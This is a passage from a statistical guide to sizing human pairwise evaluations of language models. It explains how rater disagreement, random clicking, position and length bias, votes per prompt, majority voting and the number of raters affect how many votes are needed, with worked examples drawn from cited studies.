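| Lv and colleagues | 71.4% | None | 1,834 | 1,260 |

The last column uses a factor of 1/sin(π(a − ½)), with the angle in radians. This factor follows from the normal distributions in the quality-gap model. The figures for the two studies with tie options are rough.

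Agreement can be much lower. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people who had passed two attention checks agreed only 56% of the time about which argument was better. If they had to choose one, the evaluation would need about 6,540 votes when errors are equally likely on every pair, or 4,190 when errors are more likely on arguments closer in quality. Passing an attention check shows that a rater is reading, but doesn't make similar arguments easier to tell apart.

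*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an almost identical figure that cannot be used in this way. Experts compared research ideas written by language models, and on 3,888 comparisons with at least two votes they agreed 56.8% of the time. The flip model would turn this into a factor of 7.4, but the experts could also vote "tie" or "both bad", which the researchers counted as half a vote for each side. The votes have a Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, of 0.61, while evenly divided two-way votes with the same agreement rate would have an alpha of about 0.14. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably between a tie and a slight preference, not between opposite choices.

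Agreement also depends on which models the raters are comparing. In the quality-gap model with σ = s, raters agree on 67% of pairs when the two models are equally good and 77% when one model wins 80% of the votes, because more of the quality gaps are large. The Chatbot Arena experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of comparisons with Llama 2 13B and 79.4% with the stronger GPT-3.5 Turbo. A team planning to compare two models of similar quality should therefore measure agreement on answers from models that are also similar in quality.

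### Random clicking and position bias

Some raters click without reading. If a share g of votes is random, half of those votes go to the better answer by chance, so the effect is the same as a flip rate of g/2. The number of votes needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − g)², or 1.23 if 10% of votes are random. If raters also get 20% of the remaining votes wrong, the margin shrinks to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of its true size, and the team needs about 2,690 votes instead of the 2,180 it would need without the random votes.

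Removing these raters is difficult because a random vote looks like any other. Chiang and colleagues tested a method that compares each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They identified 25 abnormal users by hand, including people who typed "hi" a hundred times or entered garbled text, and chose 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, the method flagged 13 of the abnormal users and missed the other 12, and it wrongly flagged one of the normal users.

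If the software randomly decides which model appears on the left, a rater who always picks the left-hand answer has the same effect as one who votes at random, because each vote is equally likely to go to either model. Without random ordering, the habit creates a false lead. If 10% of votes go to the left-hand answer regardless of quality and B is always on the left, B wins 55% of votes against an equal model. With random ordering, B wins 50%, and the habit only multiplies the number of votes needed by 1.23.

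In Zhao and colleagues' data, raters showed little overall preference for either position. They chose the answer labelled A 9,107 times and B 9,392 times, or 50.8% for B. However, the totals could also be nearly even if some raters favoured A and others favoured B, and both groups would still add noise.

Random ordering does not remove a preference for a feature that one model's answers have more often, such as length. Suppose A and B each give the better answer half the time, but B's answers are always longer. Raters miss the better answer 15% of the time when it is the longer one and 25% when it is the shorter one. They are still wrong 20% of the time on average, but B wins 55% of votes. Collecting more votes makes the team more certain of B's lead, even though it comes entirely from length.

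Voters on several sites prefer longer answers. When Zhao and colleagues added answer length to the statistical model behind their rankings, they got a coefficient of 0.141, and they cite 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, 0.27 for Vision Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena. If two answers differ by one unit on the length measure but are otherwise equal, these coefficients imply that the longer one wins between 53.5% and 58% of votes. Longer answers may also contain more useful detail, so the effect may not be entirely due to rater error.

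### Counting the noise twice

A team should apply these factors only to a margin that does not yet include rater noise. If its pilot gave a win rate of 53%, the raters' mistakes have already reduced the margin, and the formula gives 2,180 votes without any adjustment. Multiplying by 2.78 would count the noise twice and raise the number to about 6,060. Win rates on public leaderboards, Lee's estimates from pilots and any threshold a team sets in votes cast also need no adjustment.

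The team needs the adjustment when it starts from a claim about the answers themselves, such as that one model is more accurate on 55% of prompts, or from expert raters' win rate when it plans to use less careful raters. In the second case, the adjustment should account only for the difference between the two groups. If experts with a flip rate of 0.1 gave B 54% of votes, raters with a flip rate of 0.2 would give it 53%, and the votes needed would rise from 1,227 to 2,181.

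### If disagreement is information

All of this assumes that the team wants to find the better answer, not measure what people prefer. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole distribution of people's responses as the truth, and contrasts this with earlier work in which each noisy label has a known chance of matching the correct one, as in the flip model. It also cites a claim that people's responses to the same item differ mostly because of perspective or ambiguity, not noise. Its datasets concern offensive and toxic language, where people have more reason to differ than they do about whether a program runs.

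Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a single right answer, and most of the additional disagreement between experts and visitors to mistakes by the visitors.

A team that wants to know what people prefer can explain the same votes without assuming any rater errors. Suppose that on 55% of prompts, 80% of people prefer B's answer, and on the other 45%, only 20% do. B wins 53% of votes, as in the example with a flip rate of 0.2, but here 53% is the true preference rate. The team still needs about 2,180 votes to detect it. Rater error hasn't raised that number from 785, because 785 would apply to a population in which everyone agreed on each prompt, and that population would have different preferences.

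Slips and guesses still shrink the margin for this team, and repeat votes by the same rater help measure them. Zhao and colleagues asked experts to judge comparisons again after at least two weeks, and the experts made the same choice 94% of the time. If the 6% of changes came from independent slips, the same arithmetic as for agreement raises the number of votes by a factor of 1/(2 × 0.94 − 1), or 1.14. Detecting a 55% share of people's stable preferences would then take about 890 votes. The 82% agreement between different experts gives a factor of 1.56, but most of that increase comes from differences that a team studying preferences would want to keep.

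Other raters may be much less consistent. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would multiply the number of votes needed by 2.78 if every changed choice were a slip.

Raters can also be consistently wrong. An expert who doesn't check citations may prefer the same badly sourced answer both times, and neither repeat votes nor agreement with a colleague who doesn't check them either will reveal the error.

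## Whether to buy more prompts or more votes per prompt

A team with a budget of 2,180 votes can collect one vote on each of 2,180 prompts or three votes on each of about 727. If prompts are free, one vote per prompt gives the most precise win rate. Several votes per prompt become worthwhile when each new prompt costs money. They also don't reduce precision when the team wants a conclusion about only one particular set of prompts.

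### Two parts of the variance

On any given prompt, some share of all possible raters would vote for B's answer. The variance of this share from prompt to prompt is τ². Individual raters also differ on the same prompt, and σ² is the average variance of a vote within a prompt. With K votes on each of N prompts, B's share of the votes has a variance of

τ²/N + σ²/(NK)

The formula follows from the variance of a single prompt's average vote. That average differs from the overall win rate partly because win rates vary between prompts (variance τ²) and partly because the K raters are a sample of all raters (variance σ²/K). Averaging over N independent prompts divides both terms by N. Adding a prompt therefore reduces both terms, while adding a vote to an existing prompt reduces only the second. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same formula for language models that answer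 each benchmark question K times, and notes that raising K has little effect once σ²/K is much smaller than τ².

For a fixed total of n = NK votes, the variance is (Kτ² + σ²)/n. This is smallest at K = 1, unless prompts don't differ at all (τ² = 0), in which case K has no effect.

In the running example, raters pick the worse answer 20% of the time. B therefore gets 80% of the votes on prompts where its answer is better and 20% on the others. For two closely matched models, this gives τ² = 0.3² = 0.09 and σ² = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which add up to the variance of 0.25 for a single vote. The number of prompts needed for 80% power is

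N = 7.85 × (τ² + σ²/K) / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 and δ is the margin in votes, 0.03. The last column of the table adds the cost of prompts, in units of one vote, if a prompt costs as much as four votes:

| Votes per prompt (K) | Prompts needed | Votes needed | Total cost if a prompt costs four votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,180 | 2,180 | 10,901 |
| 2 | 1,483 | 2,965 | 8,895 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 8,750 |
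| 5 | 1,064 | 5,320 | 9,576 |
| 10 | 924 | 9,244 | 12,942 |

Collecting three votes per prompt instead of one cuts the number of prompts needed for 80% power by 43% but raises the number of votes by 72%. If the team keeps to 2,180 votes and puts three on each prompt, power falls from 80% to 57%.

Extra votes can also replace prompts only up to a point. However large K is, the team needs at least 785 prompts, the number it would need if raters made no errors. With 500 prompts, the evaluation's power can't exceed 61%.

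A team can estimate both variances from the agreement rate a. Two raters who vote on the same pair disagree 2σ² of the time on average, so σ² = (1 − a)/2. For closely matched models, the total variance of a vote is about 0.25, and subtracting σ² leaves τ² ≈ (2a − 1)/4. This conversion is safer than the one from agreement to flip rate because it describes only how votes vary, and doesn't depend on which pairs raters get wrong or whether they are wrong at all.

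When prompts have several votes each, the team should average the votes within each prompt and calculate the standard error from the N averages. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent. In the running example, a team that pooled its votes would declare a difference between two equally good models about 13% of the time with three votes per prompt and 34% of the time with ten, instead of 5%.

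These formulas assume one answer from each model per prompt, so τ² includes random variation in the models' answers. If the team generates new answers for every extra vote, that variation becomes part of σ², and its effect shrinks as K grows. The extra votes then add more precision, but the team can no longer use them to measure how often raters agree on the same pair.

### When each prompt has its own cost

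Suppose a specialist spends 40 minutes writing and checking a task, and a rater spends ten minutes comparing the two answers. A prompt then costs as much as four votes. The total cost is N × (prompt cost + K × vote cost), and the K that gives the required variance at the lowest cost is

K = √((prompt cost / vote cost) × (σ²/τ²))

In the running example, the optimal number of votes per prompt is √(4 × 1.78), or 2.67, so the team should collect three. That costs about 20% less than collecting one vote per prompt, and collecting two or four would cost less than 4% more than three. Two votes per prompt are cheaper than one whenever a prompt costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a vote.

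The next table gives the best whole number of votes per prompt for closely matched models. Besides 68%, it includes the agreement rates of experts judging scientific answers (82%) and long research reports (71%), and of people judging arguments (56%).

| Agreement | Prompt costs 1 vote | 4 votes | 10 votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 71% | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 68% | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
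| 56% | 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

More than ten votes per prompt is the best choice only when raters agree little and prompts are very expensive.

The prompt cost should include only what the team pays for once per prompt, such as writing and checking the prompt, preparing any files and running the two models. Reading time belongs in the vote cost because every new rater has to read the prompt. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) notes that the cost of human evaluation depends mainly on the input, not the output. A long prompt may therefore be expensive to evaluate, but that is not a reason to collect more votes on it.

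For a general chatbot, prompts are often nearly free. A developer may have millions in its logs, and every Chatbot Arena visitor supplies one. For expert tasks that take hours to write, a prompt can easily cost more than a vote.

### When only these prompts matter

A team may only need to know which model people prefer on a fixed set of prompts, such as 300 standard requests that its product must handle. The choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty, so τ² drops out and the variance is σ²/(NK). As long as every prompt gets the same number of votes, only the total matters.

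If B's vote share on the set is 53% and raters are as noisy as in the running example, the team needs about 1,395 votes in total. It can spread them over 300 prompts at about five each, or over 1,395 prompts at one each. But with one vote per prompt, it can't separate σ² from τ², so it would have to use the full variance of 0.25, which makes the confidence interval 25% wider than necessary.

Collecting more votes per prompt makes the result more certain only for the prompts in the set. Suppose model B gives the better answer on 55% of all prompts and the team draws 100 at random. Model A wins on more prompts than B in about 13% of such sets, and the two models tie in another 5%. Thousands of votes on one of those sets would only make the team more certain of a result that doesn't hold for prompts in general.

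### Taking a majority vote

Many teams collect three or five votes per prompt and keep only the majority's choice. This corrects many individual mistakes. With a flip rate of 20%, the majority of three raters picks the worse answer on 10.4% of prompts, and the majority of five on 5.8%. The margin recovers towards its error-free value of 0.05, so the team needs fewer prompts:

| Votes per prompt | Observed win rate by majority | Prompts needed | Votes needed |
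|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 2,180 | 2,180 |
| 3 | 54.0% | 1,251 | 3,754 |
| 5 | 54.4% | 1,004 | 5,020 |

The gain in accuracy doesn't make up for the extra votes. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove this for a closely related problem in *Don't Label Twice*. They compare two classifiers, programs that sort examples into two categories, using labels from fallible people. When the classifiers disagree on an example, a label is in effect a vote for one of them. With a large enough budget, collecting one label on each of as many examples as possible gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. The proof covers only large budgets, but a search over nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, margin and budget found no exception at smaller budgets.

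The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so tripling the votes per prompt reduces the total number of votes only if it multiplies the margin by more than √3, or about 1.73. If each rater is right with probability q, taking the majority of three votes multiplies the margin by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is 1.32 when q is 80% and never more than 1.5. A majority of three therefore requires at least a third more votes in total than one vote per prompt, even when raters are very noisy, and nearly three times as many when they are very accurate.

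Dorner and Hardt say their advice may fail when unlabelled examples have a substantial cost, as in the previous calculation. It may also fail when the aim is to estimate a classifier's error rate precisely rather than to rank classifiers, or when people make more mistakes on examples that the better classifier gets right.

For pairwise votes, the third case can put the wrong model ahead. Suppose B's answer is better on 55% of prompts, but raters miss this 30% of the time, while they miss A's better answers only 10% of the time. B then gets 43% of single votes, and collecting more prompts makes the team more confident in the wrong model. Majority voting helps because most raters are right on every prompt, but B comes out ahead only with at least 11 votes per prompt. If most raters are wrong on some prompts, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those prompts.

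A team can also save votes by asking a third rater only when the first two disagree. Dorner and Hardt mention this as a way to make repeated labels more competitive, though they don't analyse it. In the running example, the first two raters agree on 68% of prompts, where a third vote couldn't change the majority. The team therefore gets the same result as with three votes on every prompt, but with about 2,900 votes instead of 3,754. That is still more than the 2,180 needed with one vote per prompt. If a prompt costs as much as four votes, the total cost is equivalent to about 7,900 votes, which is 10% less than averaging three votes on every prompt.

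Whether a majority vote is better than an average depends on where raters make their mistakes. In the flip model, the two methods need nearly the same number of prompts with three votes per prompt, and the majority needs slightly fewer with five (1,004 against 1,064). Averaging does better in the quality-gap model, where errors are more common on close pairs. If rater errors in that model are as large as the quality differences, detecting a true win rate of 55% takes 1,570 prompts with one vote each. With three votes per prompt, it takes about 872 prompts if the team averages the votes and 1,136 if it takes the majority. A split vote in this model suggests that the answers are close in quality, and taking the majority discards that information.

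### The majority share is a different quantity

When disagreement reflects taste, the majority share can be much higher than the win rate, and the gap depends on K. If 55% of people prefer B's answer on every prompt, the two figures are:

| Votes per prompt | Share of votes for B | Majority share for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 55% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 55% | 59.3% |
| 101 | 55% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 55% | 99.9% |

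Two studies of the same models can therefore report very different win rates only because one collected more votes per prompt. The higher win rate isn't better evidence, because with three votes per prompt, a test on the majority share needs about 1,054 votes to detect B's lead, while a test on the vote share needs 785.

The two measures can disagree about the winner. If 90% of people prefer B on 40% of prompts, and 40% prefer B on the other 60%, B gets 60% of the votes but loses the majority vote on 60% of prompts.

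Miller describes the same effect in automatic benchmarks, where some researchers reduce randomness by making a model always give its most likely answer. This changes what the benchmark measures. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across questions. Always giving the most likely answer raises its expected score from 67% to 75% and increases the variance between questions about fivefold.

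Whichever figure a team reports, publishing the individual votes lets readers calculate the other.

### Why studies recommend one rating or a hundred

Published advice on ratings per item ranges from one to more than a hundred, mostly because the studies measure different things.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends one rating per item. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. The same three raters judged every system's translation of a given document, which gave the researchers enough ratings to simulate smaller studies.

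The researchers then compared studies with one rating on each of n documents and studies with two ratings on each of n/2 documents. They measured stability by checking, for pairs of simulated studies, whether every significant difference in the first appeared in the same direction in the second. Studies with single ratings were consistently more stable, in both languages and across the range of sizes. Each simulated study used newly drawn documents, so this result applies to conclusions about new text, not to a fixed test set.

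Their data also show that disagreement on individual items can average out. For English to Chinese, two raters' rankings of the systems had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 over all the documents both had rated.

This is the most direct evidence for buying more items, because it comes from real ratings of real systems. It doesn't settle the question for every pairwise study, because the raters were all experts who scored translations one at a time, and the researchers could test only one and two ratings per item. Riley and colleagues warn that other tasks, or less experienced raters, may produce a different balance of noise. They also cite earlier work with non-expert raters that found at least 15 ratings per item were needed, but that work aimed to score each translation accurately, which isn't necessary for comparing two systems.

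Two simulation studies support collecting far more responses per item. Homan and colleagues fitted distributions to seven datasets, including ratings of toxicity, hate speech and products. They used these to simulate two models. Model A was near-perfect, with responses drawn from the same distribution as the human ones, while model B's responses were shifted by a random amount on each item. They looked for the smallest number of responses that could tell the two models apart.

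With a medium shift, and measuring the average distance between a model's mean response and the human mean, the best design had 100 responses per item on six of the seven datasets. The total ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 responses. The seventh dataset, on hate speech, needed ten or fewer responses per item, and only one with a larger shift. Homan and colleagues write that counting the items on which one model is closer to people favours more items over more responses per item, but their results for the same medium shift also list 100 responses per item for that measure on the same six datasets.

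Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to labels in categories, such as toxic or not toxic. They tried totals from 100 to 50,000 and between 1 and 500 responses per item. The table shows the smallest total that gave a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the number of responses per item with the lowest p-value at that total. Accuracy compares the most common response from a model with the most common response from people, while total variation compares the whole distribution of responses:

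| Dataset | Accuracy: total | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: total | Total variation: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two responses per item were best on four of the five datasets. The fifth dataset has 12 categories, so a few responses may not be enough to identify the most common one. Its result is also weak evidence, because the simulation fitted that dataset poorly. Simulated category shares were off by 8.7 percentage points on average, while the average share is only 8.3%.

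In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) write that one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They also say that adding items helps more than adding raters when the goal is to match the majority vote, so a pairwise comparison with that goal does not necessarily need ten votes per prompt. They write that about 1,000 annotations can be enough with the right design, but that figure is for reaching a p-value of 0.05 at one chosen difference between the models, not for 80% power to detect a 55% win rate.

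Collecting many responses per comment helps in these simulations mainly because of how the measures handle noise. Suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic, and a model gives that label 70% of the time. The two distributions are identical, but one response drawn from each will differ 42% of the time. Adding more comments doesn't reduce this false distance, because distances can't be negative and so errors on different comments don't cancel. With 100 responses from each, the average gap between the two shares falls to about 5 percentage points. In a win rate, a mistaken vote for A on one prompt cancels a mistaken vote for B on another, so more prompts reduce rater noise as effectively as more votes on the same prompts.

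The simulated models also differ from real competitors. A matches the human distribution on every item, and B is a distorted version of it, so B is not truly better on any item. The choice of items therefore matters less than it would in a real comparison. In the table, 1,000 responses at 120 per item cover only eight comments, and eight prompts would be too few for choosing between two chatbots.

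In these simulations, increasing K also adds more responses from each model, so part of the benefit comes from measuring the models better rather than the human raters. Pandita and colleagues had no budget to test their recommendations on newly collected data.

For a pairwise win rate, the evidence supports one vote per prompt when prompts are cheap. The simulations are relevant to a team that wants to know how opinion divides on each item, for example to check whether a safety filter reflects the range of people's views. That team needs many responses per item because a single response can't show disagreement.

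### Double-rating a subset

A team that collects only one vote per prompt can't measure how much its raters disagree. To do that, it needs second votes on the same pairs, but only for some of the prompts.

If the team uses 200 of its 2,180 votes as second votes on randomly chosen prompts, it covers 1,980 prompts instead of 2,180, and its power falls from 80% to about 77%. Adding 200 votes to the original plan instead would keep power slightly above 80% but require 9% more votes.

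If the raters agree on 68% of the 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 61.5% to 74.5%. That interval is too wide to estimate the flip rate precisely, but narrow enough to choose K, the number of votes per prompt, for the next study. If each prompt costs as much as four votes, the best K over that range is between two and four, and the cost differs little among those values.

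The team should choose at random which prompts get a second vote, before it sees any votes. If it asks for second votes only on surprising results, agreement will look lower than it is and the extra votes may bias the win rate. The second vote should come from a different rater who can't see the first vote.

Shared prompts also help identify bad raters. In the running example, an ordinary rater agrees with others 68% of the time, and one who clicks at random agrees 50% of the time. To catch 80% of random clickers while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary raters, the team needs about 44 shared prompts per rater. With 20 raters, double-rating 200 prompts gives each rater only 20 shared prompts, which would catch about half of the random clickers. The team can either double-rate about 440 prompts or treat low agreement as a reason to look more closely at a rater's work.

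*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) presents a method that estimates each worker's quality from only one label per example, by comparing the worker's labels with the predictions of a model trained on all the labels. The paper studies labels for training image classifiers. Using the method for pairwise votes would require a model that predicts people's preferences well, and careful raters with unusual tastes could still be scored as poor ones.

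Disagreements can also reveal problems with the task, such as a vague prompt or an instruction that raters understand differently. For this reason, Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels on a small sample, then correcting the instructions and the choice of raters before switching to single labels. Two votes aren't enough to classify a prompt as ambiguous. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, two of them still disagree 32% of the time, compared with 50% when opinion is evenly divided. Reading 30 or 40 disagreements is more useful, because a fault in the instructions is likely to show up in several of them.

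## How many raters to use and how to share out the work

The team in the running example needs 2,180 votes to detect a win rate of 53% if the votes are independent. Votes from the same person usually aren't, because one rater may like A's style and another B's. A team that hires 20 raters to cast 100 votes each therefore learns less than one that collects a single vote from each of 2,000 people.

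### Why 100 votes from one person are worth less

Each rater has a personal win rate, the share of votes they would give B over a very large number of prompts. Suppose these rates average 53% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so about two-thirds of raters fall between 45% and 61%.

If 100 raters cast one vote each, the observed win rate typically misses the average for all raters by 5 percentage points. If one rater casts all 100 votes, the win rate typically misses by 9.4 points, because the rater's own taste adds to the chance variation in the votes. One person's 100 votes therefore give about the same precision as one vote each from 28 people.

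The general rule uses ρ, the correlation between two votes by the same rater. It equals the variance of personal win rates divided by the total variance of a vote, which here is 0.0064/0.25, or 0.0256. When every rater casts m votes, the correlation multiplies the variance of the win rate by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

This factor, called the design effect, comes from the variance of the sum of one rater's m votes. That variance contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times as large as a variance. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* credits Donner, Birkett and Buck with proposing the factor for medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. A rater's votes resemble one another, as patients from one hospital do.

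The effective sample size is the number of votes divided by the design effect. With 20 raters casting 100 votes each, the design effect is 3.53, so the 2,000 votes are equivalent to about 566 independent ones. The study has about 30% power to detect a win rate of 53%, compared with 76% for 2,000 independent votes.

If the team treats the votes as independent, it also gets too many false positives. With 100 votes per rater, it would declare a difference between two equally good models about 30% of the time instead of 5%. Hiring 200 raters instead of 20 wouldn't help if each still cast 100 votes, because this error rate depends on the number of votes per rater.

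This effect comes only from differences in which model raters favour. Suppose half the raters pick the worse answer 10% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. If B's answer is better on 55% of prompts, B wins 54% of the first group's votes and 52% of the second group's, so ρ is only 0.0004. With 100 votes per rater, the design effect is 1.04. Careless raters shrink the margin, but differences in carefulness add almost no correlation between a rater's votes when the models are close.

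### The limit set by the number of raters

One rater's votes are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent votes, about 39 in this example, no matter how many the rater casts. Twenty raters can therefore provide the equivalent of at most 781 independent votes. The team needs 2,180, so it must have at least 56 raters.

*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes the same limit for medical trials. When the number of clusters is fixed, there is a smallest difference the trial can detect, however many people each cluster contains. For votes, the smallest margin that R raters can detect with 80% power is about 2.80 times the standard deviation of their personal win rates, divided by √R. With 20 raters and a standard deviation of 0.08, that margin is 0.05, so the study can't reliably detect a win rate below 55%, no matter how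 many votes the raters cast.

Using the minimum of 56 raters would be wasteful, because they would have to cast about 640,000 votes between them. The next table shows how quickly this number falls as the team adds raters. The last column gives the total cost, in units of one vote, if recruiting and training a rater costs as much as 20 votes:

| Raters | Votes per rater | Total votes | Total cost |
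|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 508 | 30,452 | 31,652 |
| 80 | 88 | 7,027 | 8,627 |
| 100 | 48 | 4,808 | 6,808 |
| 130 | 29 | 3,723 | 6,323 |
| 200 | 15 | 2,947 | 6,947 |
| 400 | 6 | 2,469 | 10,469 |
| 2,180 | 1 | 2,180 | 45,780 |

Total cost is lowest when each rater casts √((rater cost / vote cost) × (1 − ρ)/ρ) votes, which is about 28 here. The cost rises slowly on either side of that number, so anything from 100 to 200 raters is reasonable. These figures assume that every vote is on a new prompt. If raters share prompts, the number of prompts also limits power.

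The limit on raters no longer applies if the team only wants to know what these particular raters think. For example, a publisher choosing a model for its five editors can treat them as the whole population, but the result then applies only to those editors.

### Estimating how much raters differ

The standard deviation of 0.08 is an assumption, and a team can replace it with an estimate from its own data. To do this, the team can subtract the variance due to chance from the variance of the raters' observed win rates, then take the square root. The subtraction is necessary because observed win rates would vary even if all raters had identical tastes. With 100 votes per rater, the chance variance is about 0.0024, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05.

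The estimate is rough when there are few raters. If 20 raters with 100 votes each give an estimate of 0.08, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.13. The minimum number of raters for a margin of 0.03 could then be from about 24 to 144.

Raters can differ much more than this. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story by a model trained to reason step by step and one by a model without that training. The reasoning models' win rate ranged from 36.7% to 80% depending on the student. The study covered three pairs of models, and its estimates of the variation between raters convert to standard deviations of roughly 0.11 to 0.17. With that much variation, detecting a margin of 0.03 would take at least 100 to 250 raters. Seven raters are too few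 to estimate these figures precisely, and taste probably matters more in fiction than in factual answers, but 0.08 may well be too low for creative writing.

### What happened in studies with few raters

The most common number of raters in the papers that Card and colleagues surveyed was three. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, examined how such small groups affect a study's results. For one study, they had 60 people score the coherence of summaries of 100 news articles on a seven-point scale, and they recruited 60 for a second study on repetition. They used the scores to estimate how much people differ in strictness and in which system they prefer, then simulated new studies from those estimates.

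One set of simulations varied the number of raters while keeping every study at 100 documents and three judgements per summary. The groups ranged from three raters who judged everything to 75 who judged four documents each. Power dropped sharply when there were only a few raters. The simulations assumed that the systems differed by exactly as much as in the original data, which probably overstates power for every group size but doesn't affect the comparison between small and large groups.

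Steen and Markert also simulated systems of equal quality and applied standard tests that ignore who gave each score. These tests found a significant difference in about 40% of studies with three raters, and still in about 8% with 60. The scores were scale ratings, not votes, so these rates don't apply directly to win rates. Three raters casting 100 votes each would produce the same 40% rate if their personal win rates had a standard deviation of about 0.11, which is within the range for the story raters.

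In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found the problem in their own benchmark, for which three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. When they treated the sentences as the sample, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly, but when they treated the raters as the sample, none did. Removing one rater changed the winner in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another.

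Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that with only three raters, no number of sentences would be enough. The second claim follows from the same limit that applies to votes. The figure of 27 is doubtful because it depends on how much the models truly differ. In their data, the models' average scores differed by less than would be expected from the raters' disagreements alone, so the standard estimate of the true differences is zero. If the models are equal, adding raters won't produce a reliable ranking either.

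*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more data a study needs when its analysis takes raters into account. Earlier simulations in *Forest vs Tree* had treated every response as independent. The new simulations use social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same raters throughout each batch. The researchers simulated one model whose labels followed the human ratings and another with 30% of its labels changed at random.

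They then looked for the smallest number of annotations that gave a p-value below 0.05 on accuracy, which compares only the most common labels. They needed 500 annotations when they drew raters separately for each comment, and 2,500 when they drew whole batches and kept each batch's raters together.

The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tried only a few fixed totals, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The true factor could be anywhere from about two to ten. It also can't be applied to win rates, because Pandita and colleagues compared each model's labels with human labels, while a pairwise vote compares two models directly. On a second dataset, in which the same 123 people had rated 350 conversations, keeping track of raters also made differences harder to detect. With 5,000 annotations, it raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045.

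### Sharing out the prompts

How answers are assigned to raters also matters. Riley and colleagues used their translation ratings to simulate different ways of assigning work. For English to German, results were roughly twice as stable when a single rater judged every system's translation of a given document as when translations were assigned without that rule. Under the looser method, a lenient rater might receive many translations from one system and few from its competitors.

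In a side-by-side vote, the same rater sees both answers to the same prompt, so the rater's strictness affects both equally and doesn't change which one wins. But the comparison doesn't remove a rater's preference for one model's style.

The way raters are assigned can still distort comparisons among three or more models. If one group of raters compares B with A and another compares C with A, a gap between B's and C's win rates may come from differences between the two groups. Giving every rater a random mix of model pairs avoids this. Raters should also get a random mix of prompts, because a rater who gets only coding prompts may appear to favour a model that is simply better at code.

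The evidence on equal workloads is mixed. Riley and colleagues found that sharing the work equally made results more stable for English to German, but giving most of it to a few raters made them more stable for English to Chinese. They attribute this to differences in how much the raters agreed. The Chinese raters agreed more than the German raters on the overall ranking of systems (average correlation 0.85 against 0.69) but less on individual documents (0.29 against 0.40). Because they ranked the systems similarly, it mattered little which Chinese raters did most of the work. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement on individual documents. There were only seven raters in one language and six in the other, too few to tell which pattern is more common.

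When personal win rates differ, a fixed number of votes gives the most information if raters share them equally. Suppose 20 raters cast 2,000 votes, but four of them cast 300 each and the other 16 cast 50 each. The design effect formula still works if m is the sum of the squared workloads divided by the total number of votes, which is 200 here. The votes are then equivalent to about 328 independent ones, compared with 566 when everyone casts 100. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the average group size for m, or the largest size to be cautious. Here the average would give 566 and the largest 231, so neither is a good substitute when workloads are very uneven.

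A cap on votes per rater prevents most of this loss, although collection slows down once fast raters reach the cap. If the team has already collected the votes, it can calculate a win rate from each rater's votes and average those rates instead of pooling the votes. This gives each rater equal weight and raises the effective sample size in the example from 328 to about 478.

### Averaging within raters

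The simplest analysis is to calculate each rater's win rate and use a t-test to check whether the average of these rates differs from 50%. The sample size is the number of raters, not the number of votes.

If 20 raters cast 100 votes each and prefer B 53% of the time on average, and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 9.4 points, the standard error is 9.4/√20, or 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.6% to 57.4%, which includes 50%. Treating the 2,000 votes as independent would give an interval of 50.8% to 55.2% and lead to the conclusion that B wins.

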